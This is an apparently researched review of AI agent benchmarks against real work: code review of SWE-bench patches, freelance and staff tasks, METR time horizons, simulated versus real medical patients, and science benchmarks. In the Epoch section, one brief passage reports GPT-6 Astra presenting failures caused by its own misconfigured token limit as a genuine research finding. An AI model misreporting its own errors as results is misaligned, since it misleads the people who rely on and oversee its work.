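METR's March 2026 study, cited above for an estimate of false fails, was mainly about code review. Four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 patches that agents had written for 95 Verified issues. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The patches came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

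The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR asked them to review it as they normally would, except that they couldn't run the project's automatic checks and didn't require the patch to include new tests. Not requiring new tests favoured the agents.

Reviewers don't always agree about what is good enough, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the standard for human work and adjusted the agents' results accordingly:

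adjusted acceptance = share of tasks with an acceptable patch / 0.68

For example, if the maintainers would merge a model's patches for 34% of the tasks, its adjusted acceptance is 50%. METR counted any patch that failed the tests as rejected.

On average, adjusted acceptance was 24.2 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, and that maintainers would merge their patches for about 23% of the tasks, or about a third after the adjustment. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing patches, even allowing for inconsistent reviewing.

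The 68% figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 55% to 81%. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at the low end of that range and about 30 at the high end. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would make 68% too high and the adjusted gap too large. There is good evidence that the gap exists, but its size is uncertain.

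The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch that had passed:

- The patch didn't fix the issue, or it had bugs.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are false passes, which better tests could catch. The third is different because a patch may do what the issue asks and still make the project harder to maintain. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted about as often overall as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its failures were only about code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

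METR also tried a more lenient standard, under which a patch succeeded if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents' scores were still only about half their scores on the tests.

METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally revises a patch after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems. The study also used only one scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so newer models may do much better.

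METR found weaker evidence that the gap was growing. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the pass rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the pass rate. The analysis covered five models, which is too few to establish whether benchmark progress is outpacing real progress.

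### Results on paid and everyday work

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on freelance projects that clients paid people to do. An agent succeeds if its work is judged at least as good as the human professional's. In 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

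These results partly support the sceptics. Agents had been solving almost all of SWE-bench Verified since June, but in November even the best of these models fell short of the human professional on most freelance projects. The index also covers work other than programming, so part of the difference may come from weaker skills in other fields.

The rate of improvement supports the opposite view. The odds of success on the Remote Labor Index rose about 27-fold in roughly a year, from 0.026 to 0.70, compared with a trend of about 5.8-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified. The starting odds are based on very few successes, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but agents clearly improved at more than small bug fixes.

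Epoch AI has tested agents on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the results with the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, and each met 65% of the criteria on average.

An average score of 65% doesn't mean they could do 65% of the work. If every piece met 13 of its 20 criteria, the average would be 65%, but none would be ready to use. Hong and colleagues say they would have rejected each one or sent it back for revision.

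One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows why a person still had to check its work closely. In a small experiment on other AI models, it set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused them. An employee who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard in analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

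No model met the standard on any task in the October results, but before publishing them Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that work. If researchers drop tasks once models can do them, the remaining tasks will always make models look as if they can't yet do the job.

### Measuring tasks in human time

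A pass rate has no natural unit, so it is hard to tell what a rise from 80% to 90% means for an employer. METR proposed a unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran models on the same tasks. A model's *50% time horizon* is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

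METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve on which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has a 50% chance of success. If b is 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon has an 80% chance on a three-hour task. The 12 hours are a measure of task difficulty, based on how long a person would take, and the model may finish much faster.

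In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon had doubled a little less than twice a year.

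Kinniment and colleagues also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Cotra, who works at METR, had explained part of the problem in March. METR's suite had few very long tasks, and Opus 4.6 could already do most of the suite, so the 95% confidence interval for the model's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had also often estimated how long people take on long tasks instead of timing them. In the January 2026 version, it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

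Much valuable work has no answer a program can check, and longer tasks don't solve that problem. METR therefore added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but on coding and optimisation they already usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested.

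The unit also looks more precise than it is. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

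ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons. If the times were consistently wrong by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The only bias ErnestScribbler couldn't test for was that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could also affect the trend.

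### Do the horizons hold up inside AI companies?

OpenAI has reported how agents perform in its own everyday research. Without human help, they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Both kinds of work are technical, so even a good average for AI research is weak evidence of how agents will do on a particular task.

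A 46% success rate on these tasks suggests a 50% horizon of very roughly two to four hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is loose because the figures may be for different models and based on different methods of estimating human time.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger. Naam converted models' scores on Epoch's benchmark index into METR-style horizons and compared them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon comes to only about 12 minutes. Naam attributes the gap to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks because a program can mark them.

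That explanation is plausible, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, an objection Naam also discusses. Suppose that 15% of real requests are impossible, perhaps because they rest on a mistaken idea. A model would then need to complete 94% of the possible requests to succeed on 80% of all requests. In METR's formula with b = 1, this makes the 80% horizon a quarter as long, while the 50% horizon falls by only 30%. Impossible requests could therefore account for part of Naam's 33-fold gap, and the rough tenfold gap at 50% is probably a better guide. Naam's horizons are also extrapolations from other benchmarks, not METR's own measurements.

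Even a tenfold gap would matter a great deal to a company deciding how much work to hand over, but it doesn't show that the benchmark gains are illusory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers gave agents increasingly complex tasks during the year and that the agents succeeded more often. OpenAI expects overall research to speed up less than these measures suggest, because other steps hold it back and people still set priorities and judge the results. Naam accepts that the internal horizons are growing, but finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from benchmarks predicted.

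Benchmark scores therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to whether agents are improving, but a poor guide to how much work they can do unsupervised. They are also unreliable for choosing between leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 167 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 164 on Epoch's index of software engineering benchmarks, yet the two models tied on Epoch's own work. Their successors, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied on Epoch's general benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the work. A company choosing between two such models would learn more by testing both on a sample of its own tasks and having the people who normally approve that work grade the results.

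## Does success with simulated patients carry over to real ones?

An AgentClinic score is evidence about medical care only if a model that can diagnose a scripted patient, played by another model, would do about as well with a real one. There are good reasons to doubt this. In the pulmonary embolism case described earlier, the patient model has the whole history in its prompt, including when the pain began and how much the man smokes. A real patient might forget to mention his blood pressure tablets, understate his smoking, misunderstand a question or put the breathlessness down to being unfit. Simulated patients also tend to be wordy and cooperative. Every AgentClinic script has one known diagnosis, whereas a real patient may have several illnesses, none, or one that nobody can identify.

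These differences matter only if they change the results, so the best evidence comes from running the same models with both people and simulations.

### The same models with people and with simulated users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine being ill in one or two of ten scenarios. Three doctors had written the scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. Participants had to choose a level of care and name the conditions they thought relevant.

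The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. They collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often, in percent, each model named at least one relevant condition.

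| Model | Given the whole scenario | In conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 |

The participants' own final answers were even worse. Fewer than 34.5% of answers from people using a model included a relevant condition, and the control group had 1.76 times the odds of model users of naming one. Using a model made no significant difference to whether people chose the right level of care.

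Information went missing at two points. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description of symptoms, and the participant mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those. Many participants then left a relevant condition that the model had suggested off their lists. About 34% of the models' suggestions were correct, compared with 39% of the conditions that participants listed, so participants were only slightly better than chance at picking the correct suggestions.

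AgentClinic grades the doctor model's own diagnosis, so only the first loss is directly relevant to it. That loss was still large, at 18 to 32 percentage points depending on the model.

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a language model in place of each participant. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of 300 conversations. The models averaged 94.9% when working alone, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop from that average to the human result. Simulated users chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, compared with less than 44.2% for people using the same models.

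Besides overestimating success, the simulation didn't show which scenarios people would find hardest when naming conditions. For each of three models, Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict the human score on each scenario from the simulated one. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference in simulated scores went with a ten-point difference in human scores, but the slopes were between −0.17 and −0.01. Ten scenarios per model are too few for a precise estimate, though the margins of error rule out any slope much above 0.5.

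For the level of care, the slopes were only between 0.20 and 0.33, but this is partly because the simulated users varied so little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated users were either all right or all wrong. If simulated scores are always 0% or 100% and human scores range from 25% to 60%, the slope can't exceed 0.35, even if people did better on every scenario that the simulated users got right.

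The study is an imperfect guide to AgentClinic. The participants weren't ill, and they used models from 2024. They also decided what to tell the model, whereas AgentClinic's doctor model has to ask questions. Bean and colleagues note that doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter, so a model that interviews well might miss much less information.

### How faithful are simulated patients?

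Research outside medicine suggests one reason why simulations are easier. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 models playing the customers in τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. The simulated customers were too cooperative and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

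In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for patients, using 21 conversations between clinicians and people acting as patients with respiratory illnesses. They gave ten models the clinicians' lines and compared the models' replies with the actors'. The actors averaged 12.9 words per reply. GPT-4o was close, at 11.8, but Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36.0 and Mixtral-8x7B averaged 89.7. Reply length therefore depends heavily on the model, and a benchmark's designers can limit it, as AgentClinic's do by restricting patients to three sentences.

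All ten models also used fewer interjections and hesitations than the actors, and their replies were closer in meaning to the question just asked. A real patient who wanders off the question may be harder to interview, but may also mention something important that the doctor hadn't thought to ask. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues couldn't test how these differences affect diagnosis, because the clinicians' lines were fixed. They also had no recordings of real patients, who may differ from the models more than actors do.

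Designers often check realism by having clinicians read the dialogues. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) builds simulated patients from real general-practice records and makes some of them vague or disoriented. Two senior physicians reviewed 32 of the conversations and judged, among other things, whether a real patient could plausibly have said each line. A simulator can pass that test and still give vague answers much more or less often than real patients do. *VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for mental-health chatbots, notes that clinicians may judge realism by the therapy sessions they know, although people write to chatbots much more directly than they talk to therapists.

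*PSI-Bench* (2026) measures the same features in conversations with real and simulated depression patients and compares the statistics, both within conversations and across the whole group of patients, rather than relying on a rater's impression.

Making simulated patients less clear can lower scores considerably. *VeriSim* (2026) adds noise to patients' communication, and three medical models lost 15.6 to 22.4 percentage points. BioMistral-7B had the largest drop, from 64.2% to 41.8%. The size of the drop depends on how much noise the designers add, and they would need data from real patients to choose a realistic amount.

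### Stronger tests

Trained actors are a step closer to real patients. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used them to compare Google's medical system, AMIE, with 20 primary care physicians in text-chat consultations on 159 cases. AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate, and specialist physicians rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures.

The researchers also had AMIE make diagnoses from transcripts of the physicians' consultations. These diagnoses were about as accurate as those from its own consultations, and both sets were more accurate than the physicians'. AMIE therefore seems to have gathered information about as well as the physicians did and interpreted it better. AgentClinic's published results can't be used to separate these two skills. The main limitation of the comparison is that the physicians weren't used to consulting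 by text chat, so it may understate their ability.

Microsoft's sequential diagnosis benchmark, introduced in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step problems in which every test has a price. Microsoft's scaffold, MAI-DxO, diagnosed about 80% of cases correctly using OpenAI's o3, while 21 physicians averaged 20% and spent more on tests. This gap is weak evidence about everyday practice, because the physicians had to work without search engines, reference books or colleagues, and the journal chose these cases for being unusual.

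*MedAgentBench* (2025) tests whether an agent can work inside a medical record system. Its 300 tasks, written by physicians, include looking up results and ordering tests. The best model when the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed about 70% of them. The benchmark covers part of the job that AgentClinic leaves out, but it has no patient to talk to, so it doesn't make the consultation more realistic.

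OpenAI's HealthBench improves the grading by using lists, written by 262 physicians, of what a good reply in each of its 5,000 conversations should contain or avoid. A model can therefore earn credit for sending someone to hospital as well as for naming a disease. When OpenAI released the benchmark in 2025, o3 scored 60%. The model writes only the last reply in each conversation, so its score doesn't show whether it would have asked the right questions earlier.

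### Diagnosing real patients

Google has since tested AMIE with real patients. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic chatted with AMIE before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched. Eight weeks later, a panel used the medical records to establish each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses included the final one for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointments (90%), and its first choice was right for 55 (56%).

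This study is the best evidence here that skill with simulated patients can carry over, but its patients were easier cases than the general public would present. Staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and people with mental-health complaints. Each patient had one main complaint and could use a laptop or desktop computer.

The reference diagnoses were also not fully independent of AMIE. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, and many of the clinicians had read AMIE's suggestions before the appointment. If those suggestions led a clinician to a wrong diagnosis that no test later checked, the study would have counted AMIE as right.

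Physicians who didn't know the source of each diagnosis and treatment plan rated AMIE's diagnoses about as good as the clinicians', but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had an advantage because they could examine the patient, read the medical record and usually see AMIE's summary.

The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations for safety reasons. That result is still compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would be a serious problem in a system with millions of users.

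Patients generally rated AMIE favourably, but lower than actors had in Google's earlier studies. Fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest and trustworthy or would keep their information confidential. Actors have no private information at stake, which may explain part of the difference.

### From better diagnoses to healthier patients

The study by Brodeur and colleagues had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's health. The best evidence on outcomes comes from AI Consult, a GPT-4o-based tool used at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya. AI Consult checks clinicians' notes and warns them of possible mistakes, but it doesn't interview patients as AMIE does.

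Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), from Penda Health and OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. The tool reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%, according to Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here*.

A later randomised trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured what happened to the patients. It randomly assigned the tool to 52 of 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a doctor. Experts gave higher ratings to the notes of officers who had the tool, and the odds that the recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 1.74 times as high. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

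The odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, but the result was not statistically significant. The adjustment mattered because some clinics had many more patients in one group than in the other. The estimates ranged from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit is unlikely based on this trial, but a modest one is possible.

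Two things may explain why better diagnoses didn't clearly lead to better outcomes. Treatment failure was rare in both groups, which left little to improve. Clinicians also didn't always follow the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and considered 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, but the clinicians fully followed only 19.5% and ignored 23.2%. Correct advice also had little effect in Bean and colleagues' study when participants didn't act on it.

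Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. A randomised study of Google's AI in virtual care, run with the provider Included Health, was still under way in August 2026 (Palepu and Schaekermann, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, 2026).

### What a perfect simulation would still miss

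Even if simulated patients behaved exactly like real ones, AgentClinic would test only whether the model can name the disease. Knowing when to refer someone is a separate skill. In Bean and colleagues' study, models working alone named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time but chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT Health failed to send more than half of emergencies to the emergency department. When friends or relatives played down the symptoms in borderline cases, its advice also changed, usually towards less urgent care. Some such failures may be due to the format of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) found that five newer models chose the right urgency 63.6% of the time in an exam-like format and 70.1% when the messages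 resembled a patient's own. The researchers wrote those messages, so the result doesn't show how the models would do with what real patients chose to tell them.

Treatment and follow-up need their own tests. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 cases, each with an actor playing the patient over three visits. Specialists considered AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of first visits, and the physicians' in 72%. The cases followed published guidelines, which both AMIE and the physicians could consult, so the results may not extend to patients whose combination of illnesses no guideline covers.

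AgentClinic also supplies the findings of a physical examination as text, but doctors often don't need an examination to reach a diagnosis. In a study that *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites, doctors reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after only reading the referral letter and taking a history. For other patients, an examination can be decisive. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi who uses AI Consult heard a whoosh through her stethoscope and referred an infant to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She credited the tool with helping her catch the defect, but it couldn't have detected the sound.

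Google's video version of AMIE can guide a patient through some examinations. In 100 scenarios with actors, evaluators rated it higher than physicians at drawing out physical signs. Palepu and Schaekermann acknowledge that the scenarios could include only conditions that people can act convincingly, and actors can't fake signs such as a heart murmur.

Finally, AgentClinic counts every wrong diagnosis equally. Suppose two agents each misdiagnose ten patients in 100. One mistakes colds for hay fever and the other sends home people with blood clots in their lungs, but both score 90%. An agent that suspected a clot and sent the patient straight to hospital would get no credit unless it also named the disease. Because every case has a disease to find, the score also doesn't measure how often an agent would alarm healthy people or order tests they don't need.

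### What simulation is good for

Testing agents on simulated patients is safe, cheap and repeatable. A researcher can present the same patient with a suspected clot to a hundred versions of an agent, which would be impossible with a real patient. These advantages justify using simulated patients to find faults during development, compare versions of one system and rehearse rare emergencies. Brodeur and colleagues used them this way to refine AMIE before any real patient interacted with it.

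Simulation is also useful for deciding which systems not to test on people. If simulated patients are unusually cooperative, an agent that does badly with them will probably do badly with real ones, as long as its errors are medical and not caused by formatting or turn limits. Success is weaker evidence, which can justify a supervised study but not an estimate of accuracy in a clinic or a claim that a system is ready to treat patients.

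Testing with simulated patients also saves less money than it seems to for chatbots meant for the public. Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 in total. Staff and software would add to that, but a company with the money to train a medical chatbot can afford to test it with people acting out scenarios before release.

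## Why has scientific discovery been tested less?

AgentBench and SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and AgentClinic in 2024, and no benchmark of scientific research was as prominent in those years. Whether science has been tested less depends on the year, who is doing the testing, and whether "science" means carrying out research or finding something new.

### Counting the benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues counted 78 benchmarks from two sources: the model releases of eight leading AI companies from January 2024 to March 2025, and benchmarks that had won academic awards. Most of these consist only of questions. Zhu and colleagues also listed 17 widely used agent benchmarks by the capability each one tests.

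| Capability | Benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 8 | SWE-bench, KernelBench |
| Acting in a digital environment | 4 | τ-bench, WebArena |
| Machine-learning engineering | 2 | MLE-bench, RE-Bench |
| Mathematics | 1 | FrontierMath |
| Cybersecurity | 1 | Cybench |
| General assistance | 1 | GAIA |
| Natural science | 0 | – |

Counting mathematics and machine learning as sciences raises the total from zero to three. The longer list of 78 includes two biology tests, ProtocolQA and BioLP-Bench, but Zhu and colleagues class both as non-agentic. Medicine likewise had two sets of exam questions on the longer list and no agent benchmark among the 17. At that time, therefore, almost every other field had fewer agent benchmarks than software.

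The count covers only what companies chose to report, and researchers had built more benchmarks than that. A survey of agentic reasoning by Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) lists several science environments, including ScienceWorld, a text game of school-level experiments released in 2022, before AgentBench. But most of the growth came later. The earlier benchmarks of scientific or machine-learning research that *SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites all date from 2024 or later. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 earlier research benchmarks and dates them all to 2025 or 2026. These dates run slightly late because papers often cite the conference version. For example, *K-Bench* (2026) dates MLE-bench to 2024, while *Act As a Real Researcher* dates it to 2025.

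Other papers describe a similar sequence. According to *OSWorld-Science* (2026), early realistic environments concentrated on web navigation. In February 2025, *Curie* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still called rigorous experimentation "a largely unexplored capability" of language models. By October, *Empowering Real-World* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of agents in industry, treated scientific discovery as one of its five main areas of application.

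Science was therefore largely neglected in 2023. In 2024 it was still largely missing from the agent benchmarks that companies reported, although researchers had begun to build science benchmarks. By late 2026 research tasks in general are no longer neglected, but much of the new work tests research on AI itself. Most of the 11 benchmarks that Wang and colleagues compare are about machine learning, and all 46 tasks that Kon and colleagues wrote are in computer science.

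### Research tasks and discoveries

The claim is still largely true of discovery. An agent that reproduces a paper's results from its data, as CORE-Bench requires, is doing a research task whose answer is already known. Some benchmarks come closer to discovery by hiding the answer from the agent. *EurekaBench* (2026) mentions tests in which agents recover an equation from data, or gather observations to work out the laws of an unfamiliar system. The designers of these tests still know the answer, so they can mark the agent's work.

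In a real discovery, nobody knows the answer beforehand. Skill at recovering hidden equations probably helps with discovery, but a scientist also has to find out whether there is an equation to find and whether the data are good enough to reveal it, which the designers of a hidden-equation test have already decided.

Most earlier benchmarks score only the completed task or a numerical result, so *EurekaBench* is designed to measure whether agents uncover meaningful insights while they look for an answer. Wang and colleagues also argue that rigour, awareness of uncertainty and responsible judgement "remain largely unmeasured".

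### Tasks that arrive with a grader

Several obstacles could plausibly explain why scientific discovery has been tested less. The obstacles are often well documented, but the evidence that they led benchmark designers to choose other fields is mostly indirect.

The most obvious explanation is that software and medical exams supply tasks along with a way to grade the answers. A merged pull request comes with tests, and an exam question comes with the correct diagnosis. A scientific paper contains a question, data and a conclusion, but the conclusion can't be run as a test on someone else's answer.

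There is good evidence that this difficulty is real. Zhang and colleagues rate exact matching as highly suitable for looking up information but poorly suited to scientific workflows, for which they prefer a judging model that follows criteria written by experts. These ratings are their own assessment, not the result of an experiment. Existing science tasks may also go unused because they are hard to grade. *SciMARS* (2026), for example, tests a system of cooperating science agents on only the 38 of ScienceAgentBench's 102 tasks that a program could grade, and leaves out the 64 that ask for charts or other visualisations.

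Scientific discovery is hard to test partly because a question may have several sound answers. Suppose two biologists analyse the same noisy measurements of cells. One discards every cell with a weak signal, while the other keeps them and corrects for the noise. They may get different numbers, both for good reasons. A grader that accepts only the first number would fail the second biologist, just as SWE-bench's strict tests fail a patch with an unexpected function name. Zhang and colleagues document that scientific tasks can have multiple valid solution paths. This probably discouraged people from building such benchmarks, although that is an inference.

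### The cost of experiments and experts

An agent that fixes software can rerun the tests within seconds, but one that designs an enzyme has to wait for a laboratory to make and measure it. Autonomous Science Bench, one of the other tests that *SciMARS* uses, reflects this by giving each research campaign a fixed allowance of experiments. These range from three batches of ten designs, for a biosensor, to four batches of 96, for an enzyme that cuts DNA.

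Experiments cost more for a benchmark than for a single project, because the designers want to test many agents several times each, and every run would use up the full budget again. Runs on the HAL leaderboard cost less than $2 each on average, which would not pay for much laboratory work.

However, cost is unlikely to be the full explanation. Many scientists in genomics, astronomy and other fields work largely with existing data, which an agent can analyse as cheaply as it can edit code.

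People who can write and check the tasks are also expensive. Zhang and colleagues received 647 candidate tasks for SciWorkBench and kept only 98 (15%) after automated checks, review by independent experts and trial runs. SWE-bench kept an even smaller share, but its candidates already existed and programs did much of the filtering. A scientist may have put some work into every rejected SciWorkBench task.

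Experts may also disagree about which answers are acceptable. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from software, where METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had already merged. Scientists judging an open-ended analysis probably disagree at least as often, but that is a guess.

### Memory and money

Designers could get around the lack of an answer key by asking an agent to repeat a past discovery, but the model may have read about it. A correct account of how CRISPR cuts DNA, for example, would show only that the model's training data covered the subject. Designers can use findings newer than the training data, but these become less useful with every new model, as SWE-rebench's tasks do. They can also invent a system with unfamiliar laws, which keeps the agent from relying on memory but makes the task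 less like real science.

Commercial interest probably mattered too. AI companies employ programmers and sell coding agents, and they can use coding tests to train models as well as grade them. The eight software benchmarks on Zhu and colleagues' list show that the companies emphasize coding, but not why. Kon and colleagues say they limited their tasks to computer science because language models already have suitable interfaces for using a computer. A chemistry benchmark might first have to connect the model to instruments.

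### Mathematics as a test case

If the lack of an answer key is a major obstacle, researchers should find it easier to test agents on unsolved problems in fields where a machine can check new answers, such as mathematics. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The computer needs a precise statement of what the proof should establish, but no reference solution.

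AI companies have tested models more extensively on unsolved mathematics than on any natural science. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every manuscript came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

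OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three came with Lean code, but about 45% of the 722 did.

This supports the answer-key explanation, with two reservations. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so it can't show whether checkable answers matter more than cheap experiments. More than half of the papers had no Lean code, so mathematicians still have to check many of the proofs.

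### What a machine check settles

A proof that Lean accepts is a correct proof of the statement in the code. Somebody still has to confirm that this is the statement in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy

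aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ

for any whole number n above 2. A short Lean version seems to say this, but it uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false and nobody could prove it. The more worrying mistake for a benchmark is the reverse, where a slip in the wording makes a hard statement easy and Lean accepts a proof of the wrong thing.

An expert can usually spot such a slip in a short statement by reading it, but some statements are much longer. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's standard mathematical library.

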